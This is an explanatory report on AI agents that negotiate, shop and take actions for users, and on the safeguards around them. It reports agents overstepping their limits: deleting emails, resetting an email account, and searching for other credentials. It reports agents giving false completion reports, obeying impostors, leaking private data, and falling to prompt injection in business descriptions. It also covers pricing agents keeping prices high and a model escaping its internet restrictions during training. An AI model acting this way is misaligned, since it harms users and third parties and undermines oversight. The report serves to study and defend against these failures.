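Instructions about substance probably matter more than instructions about tone. In Project Deal, aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Some of them may have owned more valuable things, so this does not prove that raising the asking price works. Still, a study of tone should separate its effect from that of the asking price.

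Liang and Xu's results also suggest that substance matters. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the agents divided the surplus. This probably overstates their importance in practice, because each agent knew the other's discount factor, whereas a real buyer would not know how patient the seller's agent was supposed to be.

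Liang and Xu also found that GPT-5-mini's average share for the buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when they allowed only numerical offers. A deployer can therefore change the outcome by removing the conversation around the offers, without changing the model or the user's instructions.

For someone using an agent to sell a bicycle, the asking price, the lowest acceptable price and the deadline deserve more attention than whether the agent sounds tough. A friendly tone is a sensible default if the seller would lose a lot from a failed sale.

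### When the counterpart is a person

Most of these experiments did not test models against human negotiators. A person can get tired, take offence, visit the seller to inspect the bicycle or stop replying. People can also be harder to trick. Inject+Voss asked opponents to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and told them it would not see the answers, which few human buyers would believe.

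*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and Bayesian agents (programs that use statistics to update their estimates) in the same trading games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups, but the language models chose more conservative trades. Because the groups played separately, these totals don't show whether people or language models would do better against each other.

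Liang and Xu's review reports that Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found language models more inclined than people to reach an agreement. This increased the total gain but could make its division less equal. A person who noticed this tendency in an agent could refuse to concede and wait for the agent to do so.

In a study by Chen and Huang (2026), also in that review, people acting as retailers bargained with a language model acting as the supplier. The model reproduced many patterns from negotiations between people, but it behaved consistently only after the researchers specified its minimum profit. Deployers should therefore give a selling agent a firm limit, even when the model could calculate one itself.

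The evidence that models can persuade people is stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Persuasion is only part of negotiating. A potential donor does not usually make a counteroffer, and the canvasser asking for the donation has no secret minimum to protect. In a sale, a persuasive agent could convince a buyer that a bicycle is worth $70 and still accept $50 too early. But persuasion still matters, particularly when the buyer is unsure what the item is worth. A person bargaining with a company's agent may therefore be at a disadvantage even if the agent handles offers no better than they do.

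Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, advises people who negotiate with an AI agent to be as considerate as they would be with another person. The advice is plausible because warm messages helped against agents in the competition. But models wrote those messages, and the researchers did not test whether people would get the same benefit.

### Negotiating agents in business

Large companies already use negotiating agents, mainly to buy from suppliers. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. Maersk and Vodafone also use agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan. Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit offer similar services to large buyers such as Boeing and BP.

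These contracts suit automation because each one is worth too little to justify a human negotiator's time, but together they can be worth a lot. Without an agent, the company might accept the supplier's terms or renew the old contract unchanged. An agent can therefore be worthwhile even if it bargains worse than a trained buyer.

Similar services exist for smaller traders. Alibaba's Accio has agents that negotiate prices with suppliers. FishBargain bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for used goods, so it is the closest of these services to an agent that sells a bicycle.

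Neither Liang and Xu nor MIT Sloan reports how much money these services save, how often they make mistakes or whether suppliers end up with worse terms. The number of customers shows that companies think the technology is worth trying, but it doesn't measure how well the technology negotiates.

Harvard Business Review published an article about Walmart's automated negotiations in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Any savings from before then would be weak evidence about the models companies use now.

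Commercial systems also place controls around the model. Liang and Xu list approval rules, databases for checking costs, procedures for referring difficult cases to staff, and human sign-off, all of which they left out of their experiment so that they could measure the models themselves. A company with such controls should therefore suffer fewer losses than the baseline models did in the experiment. Someone who uses a general-purpose assistant to negotiate the price of a bicycle may be using an equally capable model, but without these controls to catch its mistakes.

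## Markets where agents buy and sell for people

An agent that bargains well can still make a poor purchase if it bargains with the wrong seller. In a market with hundreds of sellers, it also has to find suitable ones, ask them questions, compare their offers and decide when to stop looking.

### Why cheaper communication could help buyers

Businesses rarely list everything they can do on their websites. Someone who wants a bent bicycle wheel straightened by Friday may have to phone each repair shop to ask whether it can do the job and how much it charges. Most people give up after a few calls, but an agent could write to fifty shops in a minute.

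Bansal and colleagues expect the largest gains when businesses have agents too. The shop's agent can answer unusual questions at almost no cost, and the customer's agent can find arrangements that nobody advertised. Shops that know customers are comparing fifty offers also have more reason to keep prices low. These benefits depend on the customer's agent actually comparing the offers.

### Magentic Marketplace

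Bansal's team, mostly at Microsoft, tested this in their simulated market, Magentic Marketplace. Its businesses are fictional restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music.

The agents can take five actions. A customer's agent can search for businesses and pay for an offer. A business's agent can send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices. Both can send text messages and check for new ones.

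The researchers measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the value of a suitable order to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music, so *V* is $22. A $10 meal with music gives a gain of $12. An $8 meal without music gives a loss of $8, because an order that meets only part of the request has no value. *Consumer welfare* is the sum of all customers' gains and losses.

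When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They still had to ask about prices and features, so they were able to get the information they needed through conversation.

Results were worse when the agents had to write their own search queries and page through results ten at a time. The leading companies' models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores other features. Weaker models sometimes failed at the basic task. Qwen3-14B, for example, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses for no apparent reason.

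Showing each agent more search results also reduced welfare. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may usually perform better. These figures don't measure the effect of adding more agents to the market.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fill the context window and produce poor early offers. The agents then tend to accept one of those offers.

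### The advantage of answering first

Every model the researchers tested had a strong tendency to accept an early offer. Agents chose the first proposal they received in 60–100% of cases and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. The tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

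An agent that accepts the first offer it receives rewards sellers for speed rather than for price or quality. Suppose three shops offer the same repair for $60, $55 and $50, and reply after one, two and three seconds. The agent pays $60. The cheapest shop would win the job if it replied first, and it could then charge $60 as well. A shop that does better work would also need to reply first to win. Sellers would therefore put money into faster software instead of lower prices or better repairs. Accepting the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, and waiting has its own drawbacks.

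The first offer can influence prices even when nobody accepts it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the opening offer in a simulated market anchored both sides. Agents on the opposite side set their first offers close to it, although no rule required them to.

Deployers can correct much of this without a better model. They could withhold the payment tool until three offers have arrived or five minutes have passed, then show the model all the offers together. A marketplace could do the same for everyone by releasing offers in batches, so that an offer would gain no advantage from arriving two seconds before the others.

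### False claims in business descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The five types were fake awards, invented satisfied customers, warnings of food poisoning at other restaurants, and two kinds of prompt injection, including a fake emergency notice that told agents not to contact competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and customer numbers won it extra orders from the two small models.

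Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the manipulative false claims but, under some conditions, still showed first-proposal bias, accepting whichever offer arrived first. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better, but deployers can't assume that a test for one weakness also covers the other.

### What shopping agents choose

Page layout can similarly affect agents that pick a product from a page, though these agents don't have to wait for offers. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags, and asked agents to choose something a typical person would like.

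They then estimated how much each change affected the choice. If an agent chooses a product with probability *p*, a change with estimated effect *β* makes that probability *p*e^*β*/(1 − *p* + *p*e^*β*). The table applies this formula to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
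| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 was the buyer, a place in the top row let the seller roughly double a product's price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when they received a plain data list instead of a web page, so the cause is not just how they read a screen. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it, but some position bias remained.

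Sellers can also influence agents through the product description. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to attract an agent, without inventing features. The new description had no significant effect in three quarters of the tests, but in the rest the effect could be large. For example, a phone case gained 23.6 percentage points when Gemini was the buyer.

Adding a single sentence to a product can let a seller charge much more for it when a model is choosing. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence looked equally strong at equal prices, winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6%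 to 21.4%.

Some of these sentences contain information a careful shopper would also use, such as a product's popularity. But one of the largest effects came from describing the same return rate in two ways, with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other.

Language models differ in what they buy, even the newer and more capable ones. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small models picked the first option at least 88% of the time. More capable models chose more consistently, but they differed in what they would pay more for. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even within one family, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for an extra point in the review score, while its smallest version, Nano, would pay $500.

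Neither preference is wrong in itself, since some travellers care more about quality. But the model makes the choice when the user has not. A user who says only "find me a hotel under $400" gives the agent no reason to save them $146. The mandate should therefore include a maximum price and how the user weighs price against quality. Software can also shuffle the options before the model sees them. This stops a website from winning sales through its ranking, but a model that always picks the first option will then choose at random.

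### Do pricing agents keep prices high?

Comparing shops carefully doesn't help the user much if they all charge too much. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents setting prices for competing firms reached high prices without being instructed to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this effect breaks down.

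Two sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a message if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Keppo and colleagues use a model in which both sellers charge the competitive price forever after any cut. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period at the high price, *D* its profit in the period when it undercuts the other, and *N* its profit per period at the competitive price. Keeping the high price pays if the seller's discount factor, which is higher for more patient sellers, is at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*). If these profits are $10, $16 and $6 a day, the discount factor must be at least 0.6.

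Their experiments mostly followed this logic, with agents that used the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

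The patient agents' written reasoning stressed avoiding price wars, but such text does not reliably show what caused their choices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did not lower prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the sales and most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language model agents that saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An inspector who checked only the model and the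 prompt could miss this difference.

The evidence from real markets is about older pricing software. Research summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. Competition law generally requires an agreement, which is hard to prove if two programs only tracked each other's prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason.

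The risk that sellers will keep prices high together is greatest where a few firms compete with the same rivals every day. A person selling one used bicycle has no future sales to protect, so they have little reason to hold out for a shared high price.

### Agent2Agent and signed mandates

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages and payments. In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other, whereas the Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and another agent can then send it a task and receive progress reports and results. A2A does not check whether the messages are true.

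Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers the payment. According to Bansal and colleagues, more than 60 organisations helped develop it, including Mastercard and PayPal. Its central idea is a mandate, a text that the user's device signs digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the text was signed with that secret key and hasn't changed since.

Suppose a user wants a rear bicycle light for at most $30, delivered by Friday. In AP2's original design, the purchase would go roughly like this:

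1. The user reads these terms on their phone and approves them, and the phone signs them.
2. The agent contacts several shops and asks whether their lights fit the bicycle.
3. One shop offers a light for $26 with delivery on Thursday, and signs that offer.
4. If the user is available, they see the final order and sign it too. If not, the agent relies on the terms they signed earlier.
5. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and limits, and the payment goes through.

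The signatures prove that these terms were signed with the user's key, that the shop made this offer, and that neither text has changed. The shop can therefore show that the agent did not invent the $30 limit. Software can also check that $26 is below $30 and that Thursday comes before Friday.

The signatures don't prove that the user read the terms, or that the user was the person holding the phone. They also don't show that the agent chose well. The agent may have taken the first offer it received, or relied on a false claim that the light was waterproof. A limit such as "fits my bicycle" is hard for software to check. If the user signs only the general terms in advance, every mistake within those terms will have a valid signature.

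OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a different approach with their Agentic Commerce Protocol. In its original form, the user confirmed the order in ChatGPT, and Stripe gave the shop a payment token valid only for that shop and up to a set amount. The token limits what the shop can charge but does not record what the user asked for. The newsletter Silk Road Nexus, in *OpenAI Killed Instant Checkout. OpenAI's failure is not an Agentic commerce failure*, argues that the protocol's four steps (create, update, complete or cancel a checkout) suit buying a single item better than placing an order with discounts, bundles and delivery options.

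### How much people use shopping agents

The first large test of that protocol, OpenAI's Instant Checkout, was a disappointment. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 so that people could buy products from Etsy and other retailers without leaving ChatGPT. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let merchants use their own checkouts and would focus on helping people find products. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, people researched products in ChatGPT but rarely bought them there, and Etsy saw few sales.

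Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT. Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase in ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. People who click through may already be keener to buy, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. A Walmart executive said another reason was that customers feared items bought one at a time would arrive in separate boxes.

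Walmart then put its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT, with purchases going through Walmart's system. OpenAI kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol but now uses it to let shops send their catalogues and promotions to ChatGPT, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) explains.

Later in 2026 companies tried again with agents that use a shop's ordinary website. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reports that in September Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, began letting browser agents check out at all eligible merchants. Meta's Muse reached first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch, but PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) predicts that persuading shoppers to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method will be harder.

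App rankings and open checkouts show that people are curious and merchants are willing, but not how many purchases agents complete. The best evidence from actual sales is still the Instant Checkout trial, in which people wanted help choosing but preferred to make the payment themselves.

### May a website refuse a user's agent?

Shopify invited agents in, but Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep one out. The agent is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

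Perplexity replied that users should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that agents could make Amazon's advertising less valuable, since the agents they tested were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored". But advertisers also pay for a better position on the page, and position strongly influenced the same agents.

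In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without permission. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on the question. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the court considered users, rather than Perplexity, to have "accessed" Amazon with Perplexity's software. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

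The reasoning treats the agent as the user's tool. That fits Comet, which acts on Amazon when a user directs it to. It is less clear how the reasoning would apply to an always-on assistant that decides by itself to check a shop's prices.

The federal appeals court that lifted the injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-fraud laws it relied on, and other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The court also did not order Amazon to serve the agent, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it on its website, and Perplexity can still try to get around those blocks.

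MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September. Perplexity's agent could therefore keep shopping on Amazon. The appeal concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon's lawsuit can still go ahead in the San Francisco federal court where it began.

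## Whose instructions count, and how far they reach

The appeals court in the Perplexity case treated a shopping agent as the user's tool. But even when nobody has attacked it with malicious code, an agent can act against its user's wishes by misunderstanding the user, exceeding its mandate, or obeying someone who has no authority over it.

Suppose a user with two bicycles asks the agent to sell "the old one". If the agent lists the older model, but the user meant the one they have owned longest, it has misunderstood. If it lists the right bicycle but adds the user's helmet for free to close the deal, it has done more than the user authorized. If a housemate writes that the price is now $30 and the agent changes the advertisement, it has obeyed someone with no authority over the sale.

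The agent can prevent the first two mistakes by asking the user, as long as it recognises that it should ask. Asking does not help with the third if the agent asks the housemate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's records of its coding agent. One user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another case, the agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved.

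In practice, misunderstanding is hard to tell from overreach. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Deleting the branches would cause the same loss whether the agent had misread the request or had understood it and gone too far.

### Displayed identity and verified authority

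The name attached to a message the model receives is a *displayed identity*, which the sender can often change. *Verified authority* means that the software has checked which account sent the message and what the account's owner is allowed to decide.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether an impostor could give orders to Ash, one of their six OpenClaw agents. A researcher changed their display name on Discord to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and treated the researcher as Chris. It complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and character, and hand over administrative access.

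After the two-week study ended, another researcher used the same trick to report a fake emergency involving a man with an invented name. Ash followed the impostor's instructions and emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list.

The owner's permanent ID could go into the agent's instructions, but having the software compare the IDs is safer, because a model can overlook a line of text. Either method works only on services that provide a reliable ID.

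Besides checking identity, a deployer must specify what each person may decide. For example, a buyer with a verified account may make an offer and choose among the available viewing times, but may not change the minimum price. Shapira's team found that their agents had no dependable way to determine this and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

### Requests from strangers

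*Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies from the team's attempts to break the agents. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

In the simplest tests, people with no connection to an agent's owner asked Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files and to run commands. The agents did most of what they were asked, even when it was of no use to the owner, as long as the requests did not look harmful. Doug became suspicious when a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner. It refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

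Ash gave away more when a researcher pressed it. He complained about missing emails, blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, and said time was running out. He then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, because filtering a list would be faster. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

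Whether an agent protected a secret could depend on the wording of the request. Jarvis, an agent managing a fictional owner's mailbox, refused a direct request for the social security number in one email. When asked for the whole email, it supplied the text, including the social security number, bank account and medical details.

### The agent that disabled its own email

Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash by email to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed and said it would reply only by email, but then mentioned on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Shapira asked it to delete the email.

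Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other methods and eventually offered what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting the email account on its own machine. Shapira approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. The reset wiped Ash's email set-up, so Ash could no longer use its owner's mail, and the owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

Ash reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then logged in on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had affected only the local setup. The next day Ash published a post presenting the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests even from people in authority.

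The agent could have suggested that Shapira change the password. It asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted rather than the person who would lose the account.

### False reports under pressure

Ash's other inaccurate reports came up in an argument with a researcher named Alex. Ash had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent, and Alex objected. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. Alex rejected this and every later offer, and Ash made larger concessions. It deleted the researchers' details from its memory files, agreed to delete the main memory file but then reversed that decision, and finally agreed to leave the server.

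During the argument, Ash claimed that "the record is gone". It had removed the names from its files, but they were still in the current conversation, and a second researcher soon caught it using them. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no function for ignoring messages, so it answered the next person who wrote. The argument ended when Ash's owner told it that the server was its own and it could stay.

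False reports like these can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. If the agent falsely reports that it has declined a buyer's offer, the seller may promise the bicycle to someone else. The user should be able to check the result at its source, such as the classifieds site, without relying on the agent's summary.

### What the agents refused, and what the study can establish

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher described the task as a harmless technical challenge. Jarvis had disclosed a bank account number, but refused to change the number in the stored email when the researcher claimed it was wrong. An agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message containing fake administrator commands.

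In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly dismissed the email as manipulation. But they confirmed this by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. An owner who had really lost access could not have convinced them.

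A researcher asked Doug and Mira, which used the same model, to each move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the researcher. After they compared their experiences, Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

Shapira's team set out to show that weaknesses exist, which takes only one successful attack, and did not try to measure how often the failures happen. Researchers chose their own tests, did not record every failed attempt, and stopped when they found something interesting. Several tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Doug and Mira also gave different answers to the same request, which shows that one trial reveals little about the next.

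The study also provides no basis for ranking the two models. Most of the worst failures involved agents using Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not run the same tests on the agents using Claude. All the agents ran on an early version of OpenClaw with almost no restrictions, so a cautious deployer in late 2026 should see fewer of these problems.

### Two incidents outside the laboratory

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

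Yue called this a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She believed that her instruction was lost when the larger inbox triggered compaction. The later experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues shows that compaction can remove an instruction, but it doesn't establish that this happened to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, and that she might have missed one.

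Nearly all of these details come from Yue herself, including the number of emails, the instruction and the failed attempts to stop the agent, so the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page uses the word "reportedly". Her account is credible because the story embarrassed her professionally, but nobody has published an independent examination of the agent's records. Retellings have also exaggerated the story. At a conference in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox".

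Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Even if the agent saves that promise as a rule, it can still delete emails.

In the other incident, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening candidates. Luo told the news agency AFP that he was looking for love but had not expected the agent to do this, and that the profile did not show who he really was (The Star's *Hot bots* (2026)).

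AFP quotes the profile, so it almost certainly existed. Luo is the only source for what he told the agent and what he meant. If he did mention "other platforms", the agent stayed within the literal instruction, since MoltMatch is a platform for agents. Most people would still expect an assistant to ask before presenting them to strangers as a potential partner. An agent has to rely more on such expectations when its instructions are worded broadly.

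AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her permission. She did not have an agent. An academic AFP consulted thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photographs. That would be human misuse of the site rather than an agent exceeding its instructions.

### Does human approval make delegation safe?

Deployers often respond to these risks by requiring the user's approval. The argument that this makes delegation safe has four premises:

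1. The agent asks before every action that could do serious harm.
2. The request describes the action truthfully.
3. The user reads the request and judges it correctly.
4. The user can still stop the action.

The argument also assumes that the person who answers is the user. Ash's reset met the first condition and failed this one.

**Asking at the right moment.** Yue's agent was supposed to ask for approval because of an instruction in the conversation, and that instruction could disappear. Approval middleware like LangChain's does not depend on the model remembering the instruction, but it uses a list of tools to decide when to ask, which is a crude way to identify risky actions. Putting `send_message` on the list may mean dozens of questions a day for the user, while leaving it off means the agent can promise the bicycle to someone for $30 without asking.

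**Describing the action truthfully.** If the software displays the tool call itself, the user sees what will run. A call to accept $60 is easy to understand, but a command that starts a program may reveal little about what the program does. If the model writes a description instead, it may be easier to understand, but it may also be wrong, as Ash's reports were.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this does not prove carelessness. But in an experiment described in the same article, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared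 early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, in which another model reviews each action before it runs. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own property. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also studying its own product to justify a change in its default settings. And a computer command is harder to judge than a question such as "Accept $40 for the bicycle?" Still, the decline over a session is reason to expect that frequent questions would tire ordinary users too.

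People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They surely rejected some plans over quality rather than safety. Even so, a seller may give better answers to one question about the whole sale than to twenty about separate messages.

**Stopping the action.** If the software pauses before acting, the user can say no. Otherwise, the user has to notice the problem and act faster than the agent. Yue noticed the problem but still lost emails. Companies with dedicated monitoring can be slow too. When an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.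 A stop control should end the program itself, because a message that says "stop" is only more text for the model to interpret.

Approval therefore works well for a few important decisions that the user can understand, if the software enforces the pause. It is a poor general safeguard because users give each action less attention as more actions need approval.

### Limits that do not depend on the user's attention

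Deployers can combine approval with other measures, which fail in different ways.

| Measure | In the bicycle sale | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read the calendar but not change it | Any use of the missing function, whoever asks for it | Misuse of the functions the agent needs |
| Spending limit | The agent can spend $20 on advertising | Large financial losses | Poor purchases below the limit, and harm that costs no money |
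| Reversible actions | Deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days | Permanent loss of data | Anything another person has already read |
| Drafts | The agent writes replies and the user sends them | Messages sent without the user | Drafts that the user sends without reading |
| Automatic check | A second model reviews each action | Many actions the user did not authorise | Actions that resemble something the user did authorise |
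| A model trained to ask | The agent asks about a swap for a guitar | Some problems that no rule anticipated | Problems the model does not recognise |

Narrow permissions are the strongest of these where they fit the task. Yue wanted only suggestions, so an agent with read-only access to her inbox would have done the job without being able to delete anything. She could have granted permission to delete after seeing its suggestions.

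But removing one function can lead to more damage if the agent keeps a more powerful one. Ash could not delete an individual email, but it could run any command on its machine, so it removed the whole email set-up. It would have done less damage if it had been able to delete emails but not run commands.

Permissions can also depend on who is writing to the agent. If Ash's software had blocked access to the mailbox during conversations with strangers, the researcher could not have obtained the 124 records, however urgent he sounded. This is harder for a selling agent, which has to use the owner's calendar to answer a buyer. The software could give the agent a function that returns only free viewing times, so that the agent has no access to the rest of the calendar in that conversation.

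A spending limit should cover the agent's running costs as well as its purchases. One researcher had two agents, Ash and Flux, respond to each other's messages, and the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small amount, but nothing in their instructions would have ended the conversation. In another test, Ash answered a request to monitor a file by starting two programs that would run forever, then reported that the set-up was complete. A time limit would have stopped the conversation and the programs.

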